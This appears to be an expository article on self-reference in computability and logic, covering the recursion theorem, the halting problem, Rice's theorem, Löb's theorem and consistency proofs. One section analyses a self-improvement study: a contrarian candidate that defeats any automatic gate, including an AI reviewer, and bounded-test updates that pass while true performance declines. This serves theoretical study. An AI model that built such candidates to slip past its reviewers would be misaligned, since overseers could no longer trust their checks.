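As before, `s % s` is the text of the whole program. The program compares it with the user's input and prints `True` if they match and `False` otherwise.

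To make a program that counts its own characters, let g(q, x) be the length of q:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

This prints 50, which is correct counting the line break in the middle. But if we add the comment " # hi" to the end of the second line, the program has 55 characters and still prints 50. Nothing in the program compares the string with the rest of the program, so its self-description is accurate only if the programmer keeps the two consistent. Kleene's construction avoids this problem by building e anew for each g and deriving both the stored text and the instructions from the same source.

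In the remaining example, a program simulates itself. Zhang and colleagues take it from the logician Nigel Cutland, who named it "introspection". Fix a number T, and let g(q, x) be the output of program q on input x if q finishes within T steps, and "not finished" otherwise. The program is then:

```
read x
q := own source code
run q on x for T steps
if q has finished, write its output
otherwise write "not finished"
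```

This program writes "not finished" whatever T is. That follows from its running time, not from the theorem. Simulating T steps takes at least T steps, and the program has other work to do, so its whole run is longer than T steps and the simulated copy doesn't finish within T steps. The program's output is therefore a correct report of its own state after T steps. If T is small, the copy may not even have finished computing its own source code.

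### Does the theorem need the time limit?

Kleene's form of the recursion theorem allows g to be partial, as Moschovakis and Hadzilacos both state, so g can be the universal machine itself. Zhang and colleagues insist on the limit T because the function that simulates programs would not be total without it, and they mistakenly argue that the theorem would then not apply.

Rogers's form requires f to be total, but f only has to produce the text of a program. Writing the instruction "simulate p, for as long as it takes" into a program is a finite job, even if the resulting program runs forever. If f instead ran the simulation itself and treated the output as the code number of another program, it would need a time limit to be total. Kleene's form would apply even without the limit, with universal(f(p), x) as g(p, x), although the resulting program might never halt.

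Another exercise in Fenner's notes concerns a program that simulates itself on its own input without a limit. Such a program exists by the theorem, and it never halts. If it halted after n steps, it would have to simulate all n steps and also compute its own text within those n steps, which is impossible because the two tasks together take more than n steps. Moss encounters the same loop when adding a universal program to the algebra of quines. The term for a program that writes out its own text and then runs it simplifies back to itself forever.

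So the limit makes Cutland's program halt, and the theorem can do without it. Zhang and colleagues do need a program that halts, since they want it to evaluate the simulation and then modify its own code. But a program can also simulate itself without any limit and still halt, if it changes the input. Let g(q, x) be 1 if x = 0, and otherwise x times the output of q on x − 1. The resulting program satisfies

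φₑ(0) = 1 and φₑ(x) = x × φₑ(x − 1) for x > 0

and therefore computes the factorial of x, which is 6 for x = 3. Each simulated copy gets a smaller number than the one before, so the process ends at 0. Definitions like this one, in which a function refers to its own values for smaller numbers, are called recursive, and they gave the theorem its name. The theorem makes them available even on Turing machines, whose instructions have no way for a program to call itself.

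This is a slow way to compute factorials. For x = 3, the program simulates a copy that simulates a copy that simulates a copy, and each layer multiplies the running time. Jones reports that an early implementation took exponential time for this reason. Its designers then added to the language a symbol for the running program's text and a call that runs a program without another layer of simulation. This made the running time proportional to x, but every program in the language ran more slowly because an interpreter had to execute it.

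### What is a self-copy good for?

Case interprets Kleene's theorem as an account of self-knowledge. A self-referential machine computes something about itself, just as a self-referential sentence asserts something about itself. In the equation φₑ(x) ≃ g(e, x), the function g represents how the machine uses its self-knowledge, and g can be any computable function.

Every computable function can be computed by a program that never uses its own source code. Case argues that the benefit of using it is that programs can be shorter. Let H be any computable function, however fast it grows. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that measures its own length n, computes H(n), and then outputs yes for every number up to H(n) and no for every larger one. It outputs yes for H(n) + 1 numbers. If H grows quickly, that is far too many for a program of length n to store in a table. Case describes this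 as a game in which an opponent chooses H and the program wins by using its own size.

On the University of Delaware's page, Case treats self-reference as a control structure, like the "if … then … else" instruction that lets a program choose between two actions. Case's student Jim Royer proved that neither can be built from the other alone, but together they are enough to build every control structure.

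The program that counts its characters has only a self-description, since it doesn't use its text to predict or change its own behaviour. The factorial program has a self-model, because it uses its text to compute what it would output for x − 1. Cutland's program also has a self-model, but can use it only to determine that it has not finished yet.

A program that has a copy of its own source code has a complete low-level description of how it works, which people lack about themselves. A person may know, in Case's example, that they are grumpy on 85 per cent of mornings, but nobody can see their own neural wiring by introspection.

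## What can a program not work out about itself, even with its code in hand?

A program may have no way to work out whether it will ever finish running, even with its complete source code. This is the opposite of Case's grumpy person, who knows something about their own behaviour but nothing about how their brain produces it.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to tell, for any program p and any input x, whether p finishes when run on x. A decider for this problem would be a program halts(p, x) that always outputs yes or no after finitely many steps and is always right. Suppose there is one. Then, by the recursion theorem, there is also this program:

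```
read x
q := own source code
if halts(q, x) = yes, loop for ever
otherwise stop
```

If the decider outputs yes, the program loops forever, and if it outputs no, the program stops. Either way the decider is wrong, so the halting problem is undecidable. In Kleene's notation, g(q, x) is 0 if halts(q, x) = no and is undefined otherwise. Kleene's form of the recursion theorem applies here because it allows g to be partial.

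Keller's (2010) lecture slides, *The Recursion Theorem*, apply the same argument to the related question of whether a program accepts its input. The more common proof, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024) set out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, doesn't need the recursion theorem. It uses a program that takes the text of any program p and does the opposite of what p would do when given its own text. Running this program on its own text produces the contradiction. With the recursion theorem, the decider fails for every input to the program, because the program can obtain its own text without being given it.

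Hamkins and Nenu ask whether Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, and answer that he came very close. The word "halt" doesn't occur in his 1936 paper, and he designed his machines to run for ever. He proved that no method can tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is almost the same as the halting problem. Kleene published the self-referential proof for halting in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in his 1958 book.

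As Hamkins and Nenu point out, no method can always recognize the programs that run for ever without repeating a state. If a program halts, we can find out by running it for long enough, and PA can prove that it halts because the complete record of the run is finite and can be checked step by step. If a program is stuck in a repeating loop, the machine eventually returns to a state it has already been in, so anyone who keeps a record of its states can detect the loop.

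### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that almost every question about what programs do is likewise undecidable. A property of programs is *behavioural* if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Halts on every input" and "squares its input" are behavioural properties, while "has fewer than 100 characters" is not. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide a behavioural property, unless every program has the property or none does.

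To prove it, take a program a that has the property and a program b that lacks it, and suppose that D decides the property. The recursion theorem gives this program:

```
read x
q := own source code
if D(q) = yes, run b on x
otherwise run a on x
```

If D outputs yes, the program computes the same function as b, so it lacks the property. If D outputs no, the program computes the same function as a, so it has the property. Either way, D is wrong about the program.

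Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the property "finishes within 1000 steps on input 0", because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. A decider for that property only has to run the program on input 0 for 1000 steps and check whether it has finished.

Programs also cannot answer every question about a program's text. Call a program minimal if no shorter program computes the same function. Keller proves that no program can even list all the minimal programs and nothing else. Suppose one could. Let C be a program that fetches its own source code, goes through the list until it finds a program longer than C, and then behaves like that program. C will find one, because there are infinitely many computable functions, each with a minimal program, so the list contains arbitrarily long programs. But C is shorter and computes the same function, so the program it found isn't minimal,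 which contradicts its being on the list. A program can count its own characters, but it has no general way to find out whether a shorter program would compute the same function.

### Self-prediction under a time limit

A program can't predict its own answer by simulating its current run, because the simulation always lags behind the run itself. If the program needs the simulated copy's answer before giving its own, it never finishes, because the copy needs an answer from a further copy, and so on without end. *Undecidability everywhere?* quotes Karl Popper's name for this regress, the paradox of Tristram Shandy, after the fictional narrator who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives.

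A bounded simulation of the current run, like the one in Cutland's program, can therefore show only what the program has already done. Simulating other inputs is more useful. A program can run its own code for T steps on each of a hundred test inputs and determine exactly which ones it answers in that time, and what the answers are. For the rest, it still can't determine whether it would answer them if given more steps.

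*Computational Theory of Biological Function I* uses a program called SPITE to limit how much faster a program can predict itself than simulate itself. SPITE reads its own code, runs a supposed predictor on it, and does the opposite of what the predictor outputs. This takes SPITE only a small number of steps, C, beyond those the predictor takes. So if the predictor always finishes within t steps, it is wrong about a program that finishes within t + C steps.

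In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) uses a table like Cantor's to derive a similar result. Any general method of predicting what programs will decide within a time limit must sometimes take longer than the limit. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself", and that this is why people feel their decisions are open until they make them.

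Lloyd also writes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that a general method is sometimes slow, and it is false for many individual decisions. If a program idles for a billion steps and then outputs yes, a reader can predict the output by glancing at the program's text. Similarly, Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife knew that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

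A program can also sometimes predict itself correctly. For example, it can predict that it will output yes and then output yes. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves that "no physical computer is predictable to itself", but the proof relies on a question whose correct answer is the opposite of whatever the computer answers.

### Judging a replacement

A program that can rewrite itself should replace itself only with something better, so predicting what programs will do has a practical use. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study whether an automatic gate can judge if a replacement is better. The gate is a program V that takes the current program p and a candidate q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects q. In practice, it might be a set of tests or a second AI model that reviews proposed changes.

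In Theorem 1, a program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only candidates that score higher than p, and complete if it accepts every such candidate. The theorem states that no gate is both sound and complete.

For the proof, let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0, and let the candidate be:

```
q := own source code
if V(p, q) = accept, write 0
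otherwise write 1
```

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and isn't an improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. The same construction works for any score that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another.

Theorem 2 is about a searcher, which doesn't have to judge every candidate. It receives p and the source code of a program that generates an endless list of candidates. It must always halt, must return an improvement if the list contains one, and must never return a candidate that isn't an improvement. The recursion theorem supplies a generator that can use its own source code. This generator lists a candidate q first and p in every other place. When q runs, it computes what the searcher returns for this list, then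 outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher returns q, it has returned a program no better than p. If it doesn't return q, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

A gate can't escape Theorem 1 by using randomness. If a gate flips coins, always halts, and errs with probability at most 1/3, an ordinary program can try all the possible coin flips and take the majority decision. That program would be a deterministic gate, which Theorem 1 rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct the candidate that defeats it, but the candidate still exists. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a human, because these aren't programs. That exemption is open to doubt if, as Lloyd assumes, a computer could in principle simulate a person's decisions.

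Moser and colleagues acknowledge that diagonalization, the s-m-n theorem and Kleene's theorem are classical, and they call Theorem 1 close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, since "scores higher than p" is a behavioural property once p is fixed. The contributions they claim as new are the formal model of self-improvement, the theorem about search, the results on randomized gates and repeated updates, and an exact account of which restrictions restore the guarantees. They also say that their proof constructs a candidate that defeats the gate, whereas Rice's theorem only rules out a decider. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the proof of Rice's theorem by recursion also constructs such a program. The theorem about search adds more, since Rice's theorem doesn't cover finding one good program given the generator's code.

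Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful gate accepts a candidate only with a proof that it is better than the current program, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-rewriting "Gödel machine". If the proof system is sound, so is the gate, but it misses infinitely many improvements because it can't always prove what it needs to about the current program. If the candidate outputs 1, running it will eventually show this. But the gate also needs a proof that the *current* program doesn't output 1. The current program may fail to output 1 because it runs for ever, and no sound proof system can prove this in every case where it is true.

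### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

Theorem 3 restores both guarantees by changing what the gate measures. A program now counts as successful only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps, T. There are also fixed limits on how many candidates the searcher considers and how long the generator may take to produce each one. The searcher can run everything up to these limits and return the first candidate that beats p on the bounded score, if there is one. It always halts, and as long as the generator keeps to its time limit, it finds an improvement whenever there is one among the candidates it considers. The contrarian candidate no longer works because it has to run the searcher inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

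*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach. It accepts that Rice's theorem rules out a general test of improvement and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* is more dismissive of Rice's theorem, arguing that the theorem's infinite domains are irrelevant to a machine that will meet a limited number of events in a limited lifetime.

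But a time limit has a cost of its own. Moser and colleagues prove that a program can pass the bounded test again and again while getting worse. Suppose there are six tasks, and the correct output for each is 1. The original program solves all six, but idles for T + 1 steps before each answer, so its bounded score is 0. Each update makes one task fast and gives up on another:

| Version | Fast and right | Slow and right | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
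|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all of these updates. In general, 2k tasks allow k such updates, each raising the bounded score by one and lowering the true score by one. None of these programs refers to itself or is designed to fool the gate. Occasional retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, if the new limit is long enough for the slow answers to count.

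### All programs, or this one?

The undecidability theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they don't imply that any particular program's behaviour is unknowable. For any one program and input, either the method "write yes" or the method "write no" correctly answers whether the program halts, and the hard part is knowing which.

No program can compute every value of the Busy Beaver function, S(n), but some values can be proved. A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n internal states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before halting. If a program could compute S(n) for every n, we could decide whether any such machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy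 Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof, which the proof checker Coq verified, determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

The tools for such work are programs that can output "unknown" as well as "halt" or "nonhalt". Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Turing machines deciders, part I*, each of which looks for a particular pattern of running for ever. The contrarian program doesn't rule out a decider like this. If the decider's "halt" and "nonhalt" outputs are always correct, it must output "unknown" for the contrarian program, which then stops. Anyone can find out that the contrarian program stops by running it.

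A program can also prove a good deal about itself. Consider this one:

```
read x
q := own source code
if x is even, write x/2
otherwise search PA's proofs for one that
  q halves every even number, and write it
```

The program's third line makes it clear that it halves every even number, so PA has a proof of this. Given an odd number, the program will find that proof and print it. It has then proved a fact about its own behaviour on infinitely many inputs without running on any of them. PA can also prove that the search ends, since it can check the finite record of the search, so PA proves that the program halts on every input. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for answering such questions, but the program doesn't need one to answer this question about itself.

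Other programs are less lucky:

```
q := own source code
search PA's proofs for one that q never halts
if the search finds one, stop
```

If PA proved that this program never halts, the program would find the proof and stop. PA would then also prove that the program halts, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the program never halts, but PA can't prove it. "This program never halts" is in effect a Gödel sentence about a program. Set theory proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that the program never halts. But if we rewrite the program to search set theory's proofs instead, set theory can't prove that the new program never halts, assuming set theory is consistent.

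## What does Löb's theorem say about a system that reasons about its own proofs?

Replacing "never halts" with "halts" in the last program makes its behaviour much harder to predict:

```
q := own source code
search PA's proofs for one that q halts
if the search finds one, stop
```

If PA proves that this program halts, the search finds a proof and the program halts. If PA doesn't prove it, the search goes on forever. Neither outcome leads to a contradiction. Similarly, Smullyan's sentence PN(PN), about its own printability, could be either true or false without contradiction.

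The logician Leon Henkin asked a question of this kind in 1952, about a formula with code number q that expresses that the formula with code number q is provable. He asked whether the system proves this formula or leaves it undecided. Halbach and Visser remark in *The Henkin Sentence* that Gödel's 1931 paper already contained everything needed to ask this, but nobody did for 21 years. Martin Löb answered in 1955 that the system proves the formula, and the same argument shows that the program halts.

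### The three conditions

Löb's answer depends on three facts about the provability predicate □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. They replaced a more complicated list that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had published in 1939. For all sentences P and Q:

1. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
2. PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
3. PA proves □P → □□P.

Condition 1 holds because a proof is a finite object that PA can check by calculation. Condition 2 expresses in PA that provable sentences obey modus ponens. Joining a proof of P → Q to a proof of P and adding Q as the last line gives a proof of Q. Condition 3 is condition 1 carried out inside PA, where it states that if P has a proof, then so does □P.

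PA does not prove P → □P for every sentence P, though condition 1 is easily misread as saying that it does. Gödel's sentence G is a counterexample. PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so if it also proved G → □G, it would prove ¬G. We saw that PA does not prove ¬G if it is 1-consistent.

### Löb's proof

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. The implication □P → P, called the reflection principle for P, means that if P is provable in PA, then P is true. All of these implications are true if PA is sound, but PA proves only those for which it also proves P, and these follow trivially from P.

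For the proof, suppose that PA proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S for which PA proves

S ↔ (□S → P)

PA then proves each of these lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → (□S → P) | half of the equivalence |
| 2 | □(S → (□S → P)) | line 1, condition 1 |
| 3 | □S → □(□S → P) | line 2, condition 2 |
| 4 | □S → (□□S → □P) | line 3, condition 2 |
| 5 | □S → □□S | condition 3 |
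| 6 | □S → □P | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □S → P | line 6 and the assumption □P → P |
| 8 | S | line 7 and the other half of the equivalence |
| 9 | □S | line 8, condition 1 |
| 10 | P | lines 7 and 9 |

The sentence S resembles "if this sentence is true, then P", from which Curry's paradox derives any P. The paradox needs a step from "S is true" to S. PA has no general step from □S to S, so Löb's proof must use its assumption in line 7.

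Now let H be the sentence "the program halts", for the program at the start of this section. PA proves from the program's text that H ↔ □H, and in particular that □H → H. By Löb's theorem PA proves H, so the search succeeds and the program halts. Löb's theorem covers every sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability, and, as Halbach and Visser stress, it doesn't matter how one constructs the sentence.

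### Gödel's second theorem

Let ⊥ stand for the contradiction 0 = 0′. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this sentence, it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Gödel's theorem is 24 years older, but *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) points out that one can just as well prove Löb's first and get Gödel's as a special case.

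The proof uses nothing about PA except the diagonal lemma and the three conditions, so it also works for set theory and any other system where they hold.

### A logic of provability

Since the conditions don't mention numbers, one can study □ without doing any arithmetic. The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has formulas built from letters, ⊥, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are all the tautologies of ordinary logic, together with

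□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

□(□A → A) → □A

Its rules are modus ponens and the step from A to □A. The second formula is Löb's theorem in a form that PA can itself prove, and condition 3 follows from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic in Timothy Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which didn't cover arithmetic.

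Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic and reading □ as provability in PA. This assumes that PA is sound. A machine can decide whether GL proves a given formula, but no machine can decide whether PA proves a given sentence.

The method uses finite trees. At each point of a tree, every letter is either true or false, and □A is true at a point if A is true at all the points above it. GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every point of every finite tree. For example, if a tree has a single point and p is false there, then □p is true because there are no points above it, so □p → p is false. GL therefore doesn't prove □p → p, and by Solovay's theorem there is a sentence of arithmetic whose reflection principle PA doesn't prove. Similarly, if a point has two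 points above it, and p is true at one and false at the other, then neither □p nor □¬p is true at the lower point. GL therefore doesn't prove □p ∨ □¬p, and it follows that there is a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

In GL, we can also solve self-referential sentences like equations. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if the letter p occurs in A(p) only inside the scope of □, then there is a formula B without p for which GL proves B ↔ A(B). GL also proves that any two such formulas are equivalent.

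Take Gödel's sentence, for which G ↔ ¬□G. A system that proves ⊥ proves everything, so □⊥ → □G. For the converse, suppose □G. By condition 3, we have □□G. Since PA proves G → ¬□G, conditions 1 and 2 also give □¬□G. PA would then prove both □G and ¬□G, so □⊥. Hence □G ↔ □⊥, and

G ↔ ¬□⊥

Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, which doesn't refer to itself. Similar calculations solve three more sentences:

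| Sentence equivalent to | Solution | Status, if PA is sound |
|---|---|---|
| its own provability, □p | 0 = 0 | provable |
| its own unprovability, ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | true but unprovable |
| the provability of its negation, □¬p | □⊥ | false but PA can't refute it |
| the unprovability of its negation, ¬□¬p | 0 = 0′ | PA refutes it |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that self-reference isn't really necessary here, because what a self-referential sentence expresses about itself is equivalent to a statement about the whole system.

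### Smullyan's reasoners

In his 1986 conference paper *Logicians who reason about themselves* and his 1987 puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan read □P as "the reasoner believes P". This reasoner believes every tautology and everything that follows from its beliefs by modus ponens. If it believes P, it also believes that it believes P. It knows that it works this way, which gives conditions 2 and 3. If a reasoner also believes Löb's principle about its own beliefs, Smullyan calls it a reasoner of type G, and its logic is GL.

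This puzzle is adapted from the book. Every native of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A reasoner with rheumatism wants to try the island's mineral baths. A doctor whom the reasoner trusts says that the cure will work if the reasoner believes it will. A native then tells the reasoner, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, the cure will work." What does the reasoner conclude?

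The reasoner thinks: "Suppose I come to believe that the native is a knight. Then I'll believe what the native told me. I'll also believe that I believe the native is a knight, so I'll conclude that the cure will work. The doctor says that if I believe the cure will work, it will. So if I ever believe that the native is a knight, the cure will work. That's what the native said, so the native is a knight. Now I believe that the native is a knight, so the cure will work."

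This is Löb's proof, with "the native is a knight" as S, "the cure will work" as P and the doctor's assurance as □P → P. The native's remark gives the equivalence S ↔ (□S → P). A reasoner who knows arithmetic doesn't need such a remark, because the diagonal lemma gives an equivalence of this kind for every P.

A similar remark can lead a reasoner that believes in its own consistency to become inconsistent. Suppose a native says, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." The reasoner sees that if it believed the native was a knight, it would both believe and disbelieve the remark, which a consistent reasoner can't do. Since it believes it is consistent, it concludes that it will never believe the native is a knight. But then the remark is true and the native is a knight, so the reasoner comes to believe that he is and becomes inconsistent.

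People don't believe every tautology, so the puzzles don't show that a person who is confident of being consistent will become inconsistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the theorem extends beyond proofs in arithmetic and also holds when □ stands for knowledge, if knowledge meets the same conditions. Knowledge is factive, meaning that whatever is known is true, but a machine's knowledge can be factive without the machine knowing this. If a machine that met these conditions knew □P → P for every P, it would know every P, including the falsehood ⊥, so its knowledge would not be factive.

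### What PA can prove about its own proofs

A system can be sound despite Löb's theorem, and PA can still prove of each of its theorems that it is provable (condition 1). But PA can't prove of any sentence that it is unprovable. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so if PA proved ¬□P for even one P, it could also prove its own consistency, which it can't do. If a long search for a proof of P has failed, PA may be able to prove that P has no short proof, but it can't prove that P has no proof at all.

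PA can also prove reflection for one proof at a time. For every sentence P with code number p, and every number n, PA proves

Prf(n, p) → P

as Gödel noticed in 1938. If n codes a proof of P, then PA proves P and hence the implication. If n doesn't, PA can refute Prf(n, p) by calculation, which also proves the implication. So a machine that has checked a particular proof can go on to assert the theorem. What it can't prove in general is □P → P, "if there is *some* number that codes a proof of P, then P", before it has found such a number.

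A similar limit applies to some programming languages in which every program halts and programs correspond to proofs. In such a language, a self-interpreter would correspond to a proof of □P → P for every P. nLab's *Löb's theorem*, a page in an online reference work on mathematics, notes that the language therefore can't have a self-interpreter if Löb's theorem holds in it. Python can have one because its programs may run for ever.

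### Other descriptions of the same theorems

Löb's theorem assumes a provability predicate that meets the three conditions. Georg Kreisel had answered Henkin in 1953 that everything depends on which formula expresses provability. Kreisel required only that PA prove the formula for the code numbers of provable sentences and for no others. Henkin, who refereed the paper, suggested a simple example. Let t be an expression for the code number of the sentence "t ≠ t and Prov(t)", and define a new predicate:

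Prov′(x): x ≠ t and Prov(x)

Prov and Prov′ could differ only on the sentence with code number t. That sentence begins with the falsehood t ≠ t, so PA doesn't prove it (if PA is consistent), and both predicates are false of it. Prov′ is therefore true of exactly the provable sentences. But the sentence with code number t is Prov′(t), which ascribes "provability" to itself, and PA refutes it immediately.

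In his review, Henkin objected that such a predicate expresses a different proposition from provability, even though it is true of the same sentences. Condition 2 also fails for it. PA proves that "t ≠ t and Prov(t)" lacks the property Prov′, but can't prove that 0 = 0′ lacks it, even though the first sentence follows from the second. Grabmayr and colleagues add that getting a refutable sentence depends on the particular way Henkin defined the predicate. Applying the usual diagonal construction to Prov′ gives a different sentence, which PA proves.

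Gödel's second theorem does not apply to provability defined by Rosser's idea of comparing proofs, which earlier strengthened the first theorem. A Rosser proof of P is a proof of P such that no smaller number codes a proof of ¬P. If PA is consistent, all its proofs are Rosser proofs. PA can also prove that 0 = 0′ has no Rosser proof. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 0′ with some code number m, so a Rosser proof of 0 = 0′ could not have a code number larger than m, and PA can check all the numbers up to m.

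This consistency proof gives no reassurance that the system is consistent. The philosopher Riki Heck points out, in a message reproduced in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), that even an inconsistent system can be "Rosser consistent", as long as its first proof of 0 ≠ 0′ comes before its first proof of 0 = 0′.

In a 1960 paper, Solomon Feferman instead changed the description of the axioms. We can say that an axiom of PA is safe if the axioms with code numbers up to and including its own are consistent. If PA is consistent, all its axioms are safe, so the sentences provable from safe axioms are just the theorems of PA. PA also proves that the safe axioms are consistent. A proof of a contradiction from them would use only finitely many axioms. The one with the largest code number is safe, so the axioms up to it are consistent and can't yield a contradiction.

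PA can prove each individual axiom safe, but it can't prove the general statement that all its axioms are safe, because it would then prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense. Whether an axiom is safe depends on infinitely many possible proofs, so PA can't settle by a finite calculation whether a number codes a proof from safe axioms. Condition 3 relies on such calculations, and it fails for Feferman's predicate.

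Whether PA "proves its own consistency" depends on how provability is described, even when the descriptions are true of exactly the same sentences. Rosser's and Feferman's descriptions are accurate only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove that they agree with the ordinary one. With the ordinary description, PA can prove basic facts about how proofs combine and how to check them, and Löb's proof needs only those facts. Logicians still don't know exactly how far they can weaken these conditions on the description. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) ends with open questions about whether certain weaker conditions are compatible with a provable consistency statement.

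### Systems that do less arithmetic

Dan Willard kept ordinary descriptions of proofs and weakened the arithmetic. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls a system "self-justifying" for a given method of proof if it is consistent under that method and has a theorem stating that it is. Willard obtains this theorem by adding an axiom stating that the whole system, including the axiom itself, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would make the resulting system inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem.

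Willard's systems can prove their own consistency without being inconsistent because they can't prove that certain operations always have a result. They can express "z is the product of x and y", but they can't prove that every two numbers have a product. Code numbers grow quickly when one substitutes into formulas or combines proofs, so the usual proof of Gödel's theorem doesn't work in a system that can't prove these larger numbers exist.

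What a system must give up to prove its own consistency depends on the method of proof. Some systems that prove that every two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product, can prove their consistency for semantic tableaux, a method that doesn't use modus ponens. To prove their consistency for ordinary proofs, Willard's systems must also give up the statement that every number has a next one. Willard credits Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, Wilkie and Paris with the results that limit how far such systems can be strengthened.

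*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) reaches a similar result without Willard's construction. Every finite set of that theory's axioms is true in some finite structure, so the theory is again far too weak for ordinary arithmetic. A machine limited to systems like these could prove itself consistent, but it couldn't do much of the mathematics that people use PA for.

### Artemov's consistency proof

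In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency, using the ordinary provability predicate and without giving up any arithmetic. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 0′". If PA is consistent, it proves each of C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on by checking the number, but by Gödel's theorem it doesn't prove the single sentence "for every x, C(x)". Artemov holds that Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, was concerned with the series and not with the single sentence.

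The two differ because PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers and also of structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers" after 0, 1, 2 and the rest. In some of these structures, one of the extra numbers satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 0′". It doesn't code a real proof, since real proofs are finite, but it makes "for every x, C(x)" false in that structure.

To prove a series of sentences, Artemov asks for a program s, called a selector, and a single proof in PA that the selector always works:

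for every x, s(x) codes a proof of C(x)

Artemov's selector uses the fact that each proof is finite. PA has a truth formula for the sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though Tarski's theorem rules out one for all sentences of arithmetic. Given a proof d, the selector finds a level that covers every line of d. It then writes a proof in PA that, by the truth formula for that level, the axioms in d are true, the rules preserve truth, and 0 = 0′ is not true, so d doesn't prove 0 = 0′. The procedure is mechanical, and PA proves that it always succeeds.

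Mathematicians already accept proofs of this form. When proving that x has a property, complete induction lets them assume that all smaller numbers have it. Like ordinary induction, this principle is an infinite series of sentences. The textbook proof shows how to derive each sentence in PA, and they count it as a proof of the principle in PA.

Chow (2019) raised an early objection in *Provability of Consistency*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. The example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If anyone proves the conjecture, by whatever means, then PA proves every instance of it, because checking an instance is a finite calculation. If proving every instance were enough to prove the conjecture, any proof of it would make it provable by elementary means. Heck points out that this objection doesn't apply to selectors,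 because PA may prove every instance of a true statement without proving *that* it proves every instance, and Artemov requires the latter.

Heck's own objection is stronger. Consider a selector that first checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 0′. If n doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof of C(n). If n does, the selector derives C(n) from that contradiction. PA proves that this selector always produces a proof of C(n), but in the second case C(n) is false. Heck shows that a fairly weak arithmetic proves the corresponding claim even for PA with 0 = 0′ added as an axiom, which is inconsistent.

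Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood the proposal. In a later version, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov requires the selector to come from a sound informal argument for consistency, and excludes Heck's kind of selector on that ground. Artemov adds that Gödel's theorem depends on a similar judgement, since people must decide that Gödel's formula expresses consistency and Rosser's doesn't. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks formal criteria settle the matter. But Heck had already answered that Artemov's informal argument is only an informal version of the formula that also holds for inconsistent systems.

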